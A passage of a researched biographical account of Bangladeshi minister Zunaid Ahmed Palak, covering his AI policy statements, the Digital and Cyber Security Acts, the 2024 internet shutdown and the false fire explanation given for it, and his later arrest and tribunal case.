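On 10 July he was chief guest at a consultation on Bangladesh's readiness for AI, which his division organised with UNESCO and a2i. BSS's *National stakeholder consultation on AI Readiness of Bangladesh held* (2024) lists civil society among the participants, unlike the reports of the April meeting. Palak said that the ethical problems of AI needed a "multifaceted approach", and called for robust policy frameworks, regulation and international cooperation. The Daily Star's *AI’s ethical challenges require a multifaceted approach*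 also reports him saying that AI should narrow the digital divide and not deepen existing inequalities. Both accounts rely on a press release, and neither mentions a specific rule he favoured.

BSS (2019) recorded no mention of risk in Palak's 2019 remarks in New Delhi. By mid-2024, when he spoke about the opportunities of AI, he regularly also mentioned a danger and promised a law. He was no less keen on adoption, as G Brain shows.

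### The Digital Security Act

Bangladesh already had laws against harmful online content, and Palak had a part in them. The Information and Communication Technology Act of 2006 let police arrest people for posts they considered fake, obscene or defamatory. At a conference in June 2015, Huq criticised the law's vague offences and said "laws like this cannot be permanent". Palak told the same audience that his ministry was drafting a cyber-security law and might consider changing the 2006 Act as part of that work, according to Article 19's *Bangladesh* (2015).

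The Digital Security Act followed in October 2018, a few months before a general election. Palak's 2015 remark shows that his ministry was involved early in the work that probably led to the act, but not that he wrote or chose any of its clauses.

The Act's stated purpose was to stop terrorism, propaganda and hatred against religious or ethnic minorities from spreading online. Police could search premises and arrest people without a warrant if they suspected someone had committed an offence or was about to. Rights groups objected that the offences were worded so loosely that they covered legitimate opinion.

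Global Voices (2023) cites government figures showing more than 7,000 cases since October 2018, about 86% of them still waiting for a hearing. It also cites a tracker run by a Bangladeshi research centre, which had details of 1,321 cases, evidently up to May 2023, with 4,121 people accused and 1,454 of them arrested. The tracker covers less than a fifth of the government's total, so the number of people accused was probably much higher. Because of the backlog, an accused person could spend years under threat of prison without any court deciding whether the post was illegal.

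Journalists were frequent targets. Pir Fazlur Rahman, an opposition member of parliament, said that 27% of the cases were against journalists, that police had arrested 357 journalists in four years, and that most complainants were ruling-party leaders and workers. CPJ's *Two Bangladeshi journalists investigated under Digital Security Act* (2023) describes an investigation in the summer of 2023 in which a journalist named Sakib had to answer a notice alleging that one of his articles was "tarnishing the image of the state". He denied the charge, expressed regret for an "unintentional mistake" and pointed to a published correction and apology.

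### The Cyber Security Act

On 7 August 2023 the cabinet decided to replace the Digital Security Act, and the public could comment by email from 10 to 22 August. The new bill went to parliament on 5 September. Palak moved it on 13 September, and it passed by voice vote that day. The head of Transparency International Bangladesh complained that eight days was too fast, according to International IDEA's *Bangladesh* (2023), and the American embassy said that stakeholders had not had enough time to review the bill.

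The changes from one law to the other were real but limited:

| | Digital Security Act 2018 | Cyber Security Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with non-bailable offences | 14 | 4 |
| Lowest police rank able to search and arrest without a warrant | sub-inspector | inspector |
| Longest prison term for "propaganda" about the Liberation War | 10 years | 7 years |
| Defamation | prison or a fine | a larger fine, no prison |
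| Knowingly filing a false case | no specific offence | same punishment as the offence alleged |

The four remaining non-bailable sections cover hacking, cyber-terrorism, damage to computers and intrusion into critical systems, none of which are speech offences. But the old Act still applied to people already accused under it. Section 8 also let law enforcement agencies ask the telecoms regulator to block material they had "reason to believe" might harm the country's cohesion, security, economy or religious values.

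Opposition members attacked the bill in the debate. Mokabbir Khan called it old liquor in a new bottle. Shamim Haider Patwary accepted that the country needed a law for some technical matters, but said that prosecutors had mostly used the old one over hurt feelings, and that the new one would increase self-censorship in the media. (Patwary was also the rival whom the fake Nigar video endorsed four months later. Nothing in the fact-checkers' accounts links him to making it.)

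Palak replied that the constitution recognised freedom of thought and expression but did not make it unlimited. "Your freedom does not mean saying whatever you want," he told the members, according to The Financial Express' *Parliament passes Cyber Security Bill 2023* (2023). He said that they agreed on the need for the law, and that there was "no alternative" to it for a secure Smart Bangladesh. The Bangladesh Today's *JS passes Cyber security Bill, 2023 amid huge reaction by opposition lawmakers* (2023) reports that he also called the bill "liberal and futuristic" and said it had been drastically amended.

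His first point, that every country limits speech to some extent, is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection to vague limits and to police enforcing them before any judge was involved. Huq did address the second part, claiming that section 42 left no scope for arrest without a warrant. That is hard to reconcile with The Financial Express' description of the section, under which inspectors could make such arrests.

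### Could an AI Act have worked the same way?

Many of Palak's critics inferred from this record that a law against harmful AI content would become another tool against dissent. Hossain, who wanted an AI Act, expressed the concern mildly, saying that, given the country's experience with the 2006 law, there was always a risk that politicians would use such legislation for advantage, so all parties should agree on it first. Turner-Rahman (2025), in *Networks of Control*, criticises the Hasina years as a whole much more strongly, describing an institutionalised system of digital repression that combined censorship, surveillance and repressive laws.

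A good deal supports the inference. The Digital Security Act also began with aims that few people would oppose, but vague wording and police discretion allowed it to be used for other purposes. Huq and Palak, who had defended its successor, were also in charge of the AI Act. "Harmful content" can be interpreted at least as broadly as "propaganda". Nobody could reliably detect deepfakes in Bangla, so police enforcing the Act would often have had to guess, and might have treated genuine footage of an abandoned building or a police beating as fake. Enforcement might also have been one-sided, if the pro-government fakes that Parkin described had gone unpunished while opposition ones led to arrests.

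One argument against it is that the Act had no public text, so nobody outside the government knew which offences the Act would contain, who would enforce it or whether it would cover political speech. Most of Palak's priorities were also about promoting AI, and Huq had promised a law that protected human rights.

A deepfake offence can also be much narrower than the old speech offences, because it can depend on a fact, such as whether Nigar withdrew from the election, rather than on an opinion about whether a post tarnishes the state. A law that required prosecutors to prove fabrication, intent to deceive and harm to an identifiable person would have helped her without covering Sakib's article. A government that wanted to silence critics hardly needed an AI Act, since the Cyber Security Act already let it block posts and arrest their authors.

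That last argument can also support the opposite conclusion, because if the existing law was already so broad, it probably covered many malicious deepfakes too, and the government never explained what gap the new Act would fill. On balance, the inference is a sound warning about how to write the law, but it is unproven as a claim about what Palak intended. The examples he chose make the warning more pressing. If he had talked in April about the two candidates and about proof, there would be more reason to expect the narrow version.

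Later governments faced the same choice. In 2025 the interim government replaced the 2023 Act with a Cyber Security Ordinance that made AI-enabled cybercrime an offence. The Daily Star's *Combating deepfakes in Bangladesh* (2025) called the ordinance more balanced and rights-conscious. In June 2026 the elected government's home minister, Salahuddin Ahmed, said the government was taking steps to amend the Cyber Security Act to curb rumours and misinformation, according to The Daily Observer's *Cyber Security Act to be amended to curb rumors, misinformation* (2026).

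## The 2024 internet shutdown, Palak's arrest and the rewritten AI policy

Five days after Palak appeared at the July consultation on AI readiness, the telecoms regulator began switching off mobile internet around universities. Students were protesting against a quota reserving government jobs for descendants of those who fought in the 1971 Liberation War. Within three weeks the protests brought down Hasina's government. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died, the vast majority from gunfire.

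### How the internet went off and came back

*The Longest Silence* (Raso, Afrin and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the shutdown from press reports, network measurements and interviews with operators. It reports disruption on 20 of the 22 days from 15 July to 5 August 2024.

| Date (2024) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15–16 July | The regulator tells mobile operators to turn off 3G and 4G near Dhaka University, then at 59 campuses |
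| 16 July, evening | Facebook stops working on mobile networks |
| 18 July, 1:29 a.m. | Mobile internet goes off nationwide |
| 18 July, about 8:30 p.m. | Broadband goes off |
| 23 July, about 9 p.m. | Broadband returns in some areas and more widely the next day, but it is slow and many social media services stay blocked |
| 28 July, after 3 p.m. | Mobile internet returns |
| 31 July | The blocks on social media end |
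| 4–5 August | Messaging apps fail again, and a second national blackout follows on the day Hasina falls |

Bangladesh is easy to disconnect because all its foreign traffic passes through a small number of companies called International Internet Gateways. On the evening of 18 July, the regulator told the operators of the land and submarine cables to stop supplying bandwidth, then gave the gateways a similar order. This left hundreds of local providers with no bandwidth to pass on to their customers, so the regulator did not need to deal with them directly.

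The National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC), a home ministry agency, listed 11 services that providers had to keep blocking after mobile internet returned, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and Signal. Tests that volunteers ran with OONI Probe, an app that checks whether websites and services are reachable, suggest that providers applied the order unevenly. Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp failed most consistently, while Imo, Skype and Viber mostly worked. Instagram was not on the list but failed in almost every test. In many failed tests, the phone reached the right server, but the connection dropped just after its first, unencrypted message. That pattern points to deliberate filtering, because a damaged line would usually have stopped the phone from reaching the server at all.

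Operators also told Raso and colleagues that NTMC had installed its own filters in the core of the mobile networks, so it could block a service without asking the companies. The measurements can't show how much NTMC used these filters that July. But because a security agency could already cut off services unseen, the campaigners' "police state" warning about the 2024 draft policy seems less speculative.

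### The data centre fire

Palak gave different explanations for the mobile and broadband outages. He acknowledged that the government had suspended mobile internet, and said this was to support law enforcement. He blamed the broadband outage on arsonists, who he said had started a fire that damaged a data centre in the Mohakhali area of Dhaka. He also claimed that staff at three data centres there had shut down their servers because they feared an attack, according to the Internet Society's *Bangladeshi internet blackout due to government orders not data center fire*. The regulator repeated the claim about the fire in a text message to mobile customers.

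The internet providers' association disputed at the time that a fire had caused the blackout, saying the fire was in an adjacent building and had damaged some overhead cables, which affected at most 20% of the national network. Developing Telecoms' *Bangladesh internet blackout not caused by data centre fires* puts the limit at 25% of users, because the major providers did not keep servers at the site and traffic could take other routes. It also cites a report that broadband failed hours after the fires were out. Damaged cables could explain slow service in parts of Dhaka, but they could hardly explain a whole country going offline in one evening.

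There was a fire, but a later official inquiry found that it had no connection with the shutdown. The Internet Society instead summarized the inquiry as denying that there was a fire.

In July, Palak gave the public a false explanation for the internet shutdown, a matter within his own ministry. Less than two months earlier, at the ITU meetings in Geneva, he had warned that false information could damage the credibility of institutions. Whether he knew the explanation was false depends on who ordered the shutdown.

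### Who gave the orders

After Hasina fell, the interim government put Nahid Islam in charge of Palak's old ministry, and he appointed a seven-member committee to investigate. It submitted a preliminary report on 13 August 2024. According to BSS's *Palak, NTMC responsible for internet shutdown* (2024), the committee divided responsibility as follows:

- On Palak's verbal instruction, the regulator's chairman, Mohiuddin Ahmed, stopped and restored mobile internet on 15–16 July, and broadband on 18–23 July and 5 August.
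- NTMC ran the mobile shutdown from 17 to 28 July and again on 5 August.

The committee therefore attributed the broadband blackout to Palak but the longer mobile blackout to an agency under a different minister. The Daily Star's *Data centre fire had no connection with internet shutdown* divides responsibility the same way, as does BSS, but Dhaka Tribune's *Probe reveals deliberate internet blackout to suppress quota reform movement* (2024) describes both bodies as acting on Palak's direct orders. In its press release, the ministry also accused him of misleading the nation about the fire.

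The committee's report warrants caution. It was preliminary, and the committee had very little time. (The Daily Star dates its formation to 11 July, before the shutdown, presumably a slip for 11 August.) Islam had been a coordinator of the student protests, and detectives had taken him from a hospital into custody during the shutdown. Officials at the regulator also had an obvious interest in saying they had only followed a minister's orders.

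However, later evidence supports the main finding. Officials from three gateways, a land-cable operator and the submarine cable company told Raso and colleagues that the regulator had instructed them to cut service. The submarine cable official also described a personal call from Palak. The researchers found no written order for most of the measures, only phone calls and WhatsApp messages.

Experts quoted in The Financial Express' *Experts favour written orders to prevent future blackouts* said existing law might allow restrictions in a particular area for a valid reason, but not an indefinite nationwide shutdown. They wanted future orders to be in writing and to state the reasons. A written order would have given citizens something to challenge in court and made it much harder for a minister to blame the shutdown on a fire.

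### Palak's demands on Meta and TikTok

On 17 July, the day before the blackout, Palak said that social media platforms should be accountable for preventing rumours. After broadband returned, he drew more criticism for continuing to post on Facebook and TikTok while the public could not use them normally. He alleged that social media companies were responsible for many of the deaths in the uprising and pressed them to remove posts. He met their representatives at the end of July and was particularly frustrated with Meta.

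He asked Meta why it had allowed posts from the verified page of Khaleda Zia, the former prime minister and BNP leader, while she was a prisoner. He also asked why it had not blocked a post in which Tarique Rahman called the police and other forces "Sheikh Hasina's killer forces".

Rahman's phrase was an inflammatory opinion about forces that were shooting protesters, not a deepfake or a fabricated report. The complaint about Zia's page concerned who was speaking rather than whether the posts were true. Palak may also have given Meta examples of dangerous falsehoods, since many rumours were circulating that month. But these two examples are the best evidence of what he thought a platform should take down, and they make it harder to believe that he would have read "harmful content" in the Proposed AI Act narrowly.

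### Arrest, murder cases and the corruption case

On 6 August 2024, the day after Hasina fled, airport staff stopped Palak from boarding a flight to Delhi, and immigration officers detained him. According to press reports from 14 August, police then arrested him in the Nikunja area of Dhaka, together with a former deputy speaker, over a murder case filed at Paltan police station. bdnews24.com (September 2026) gives the date of his arrest as 15 August. He has been in custody since.

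Police have repeatedly questioned Palak on remand in murder and attempted murder cases. He told a court in April 2025 that he had no involvement in the killings, and his lawyers have opposed the remand requests. One of his lawyers, Tarikul Islam, complained in September 2026 that the authorities kept adding Palak to new cases, that courts refused him bail, and that he had been denied justice. No conviction in the murder cases is known.

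The Anti-Corruption Commission filed a separate case on 12 December 2024. It alleges that Palak acquired assets worth 87.35 million taka that his known income could not explain, and that he laundered money through 25 bank accounts in his name, with deposits of 320.5 million taka and withdrawals of 298.5 million. Large deposits and withdrawals do not by themselves prove bribery. The commission had still not submitted its investigation report when it was due on 28 September 2026. The court gave it until 23 November, but it is unclear whether it met that deadline.

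That December the press also covered a review of ICT projects from Palak's time, which found that the government could save about 70 billion taka on 21 of them. Savings from cutting projects are not necessarily stolen money, but some later accounts reported the figure as embezzlement.

### The Tribunal's case over the shutdown

The most serious case is before the International Crimes Tribunal, where Palak's co-accused is Sajeeb Wazed Joy, Hasina's son and her former adviser on ICT. Prosecutors filed formal charges in December 2025. The Daily Observer's *Trial against Joy, Palak begins, discharge pleas rejected* (2026) reported that the Tribunal rejected the pleas for discharge on 21 January 2026. The Tribunal framed three charges of crimes against humanity the same day. Joy is a fugitive and has a state-appointed lawyer.

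The first charge is incitement, for a provocative Facebook post that prosecutors allege Palak published on 14 July 2024, on Joy's instruction or with his approval, and that they say triggered attacks on protesters the next day. The second is that the internet shutdown facilitated violent repression, which led to at least 28 deaths. The third concerns the killing of 34 people in Uttara, a district of Dhaka. The then chief prosecutor, Tajul Islam, told the Tribunal that Joy decided on the shutdown after consulting Hasina and that Palak carried it out, according to BSS's *ICT indicts Joy, Palak for facilitating crimes via internet shutdown* (2026), where "ICT" means the Tribunal.

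Witnesses have mostly addressed how the shutdown happened. On 12 April, internet provider Imdadul Haque Molla testified that it was a government decision, not the result of a fire, according to The Daily Observer's *Govt orders internet blackout during July Uprising, says witness* (2026). Four days later, an official of the regulator, whose name the Tribunal withheld, described a WhatsApp group called "18 July ICT Operations". He said he had created it on the orders of a director general, Kazi Mustafizur Rahman, who then told the cable operators on a group call to cut the supply, according to bdnews24.com's *Internet shut down via WhatsApp group on Palak’s orders* (2026).

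This official said Rahman had told him that Palak instructed the regulator's chairman, so he knew of Palak's role only secondhand. He also said that higher authorities had approved and documented everything, but the 2024 inquiry found that the chairman had acted without administrative approval. Both could be true if the chairman's superiors agreed to the shutdown but nobody followed the formal procedure.

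Mirza Kamal Ahmed, who ran the state submarine cable company in 2024, gave more direct evidence. He said Rahman called him at about 8:45 p.m. on 18 July, and Palak called at about 9 p.m. to ask why the company was not complying. Ahmed told Palak it would take 15 minutes, and Palak asked him to confirm when it was done. Both cables were off within the 15 minutes, according to The Financial Express' *Former state minister Palak allegedly ordered internet shutdown during July protests*. Ahmed may be the cable official whom Raso and colleagues interviewed, or that official's source, so the two accounts should not count as independent confirmation.

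Shabab Hossain Meher, a 23-year-old law graduate who had coordinated the protests at BRAC University, testified as the ninth witness on 13 September 2026. He told the Tribunal that Palak had carried out the blackout on Hasina's order and under Joy's supervision, according to Manab Zamin's *কাঠগড়ায় দাঁড়িয়ে পলকের ৩ আর্জি* (2026). He also described police and ruling-party supporters firing on protesters outside the university on 18 July. His testimony is useful on the violence, but as a student organiser he was in no position to observe how Hasina, Joy and Palak divided the decisions.

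The evidence that Palak helped order the broadband shutdown is strong, but its link to the deaths is harder to prove. Raso and colleagues counted 143 deaths in press reports from 18 to 23 July and noted that the worst violence and the most complete blackouts broadly coincided. They warned that they could not draw precise statistical conclusions without verified deaths by day and time. A government might cut the internet because violence is getting worse, in which case the two would coincide even if the blackout caused none of the violence. Prosecutors can plausibly argue that the blackout hid the shootings and made it harder for people to warn one another, but they still have to connect it to particular killings and show what Palak knew at the time.

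The incitement charge has a similar difficulty, because the prosecution needs evidence that the attackers were responding to Palak's post. Ruling-party student activists attacked protesters on 15 July. But Hasina had made a remark on 14 July that protesters took as comparing them to wartime collaborators, and tensions were already high that evening.

In July 2026, after new charges against 41 people in a different case, Human Rights Watch said in *Fair Trial Concerns at Tribunal* (2026) that the authorities were failing to uphold international legal standards at the Tribunal. It warned that these failures could deny victims justice and put political opponents in prison unfairly, according to Manab Zamin's *আইসিটি’র বিচার প্রক্রিয়া নিয়ে এইচআরডব্লিউর উদ্বেগ* (2026). David Bergman (2026) argued in *A new flawed justice system?*, a two-part series for JusticeInfo, that despite several reforms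 the Tribunal was using the same flawed laws as under Hasina, and sometimes worse ones.

These criticisms concern the Tribunal in general and do not make the cable manager's testimony false, but they do affect how much weight a conviction would carry. At the September hearing, Palak asked for two hours before the cross-examination, partly to talk to his lawyer, and the prosecutor opposed the request. By then, the Tribunal's two benches had given verdicts in six cases from the uprising and sentenced 16 people to death, according to BSS's *Two more crimes against humanity cases over July uprising await verdict* (2026). Palak's case was not one of the two then awaiting judgment, and the Tribunal appears not to have given a verdict against him by early December 2026.

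### AI policy after Palak

The interim government inherited the ICT Division and an unfinished AI policy. It had a draft digital strategy by February 2025, but AI policy came later. In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme and the ICT Division published an AI readiness report. Work on the report had begun under Palak, and the Division had written the main policies in the field it was helping to assess.

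The draft National AI Policy for 2026–2030 followed in January 2026. Its oversight committee would need an Act of Parliament, whereas NAICE, proposed in the 2024 draft, would have had no legal basis. An Act could give the committee the power to demand records or reverse a decision, which would have helped the welfare applicant whom a faulty system had turned down.

The shutdown is a good argument for the change. NAICE would have owed its existence to a division whose minister, according to the inquiry, had broadband cut off by verbal order. It would also have had little power over NTMC, which belonged to the home ministry. A committee with legal powers over every ministry could at least ask a security agency what its systems were doing, if the Act did not exempt national security.

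The new draft's main bodies do not exist yet. The Act was still unwritten that January, and the interim government could not have passed one because Bangladesh had no sitting parliament. The government also had only a few weeks left in office. Until parliament acted, no institution would be bound to carry out the policy, the same weakness that Wasif had found in the 2020 strategy.

The new draft covers 2026 to 2030, whereas the 2024 draft relied on a strategy revised every two years. A fixed period gives critics a date by which to judge the results, but five years is a long time in AI, and much of the first year passed without an adopted policy.

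The government elected in February 2026 did not adopt the inherited draft unchanged. In Shanghai that July, its IT minister mentioned a planned "human-centric" policy, but the 2024 draft also had a human-centred principle, alongside its surveillance clause.
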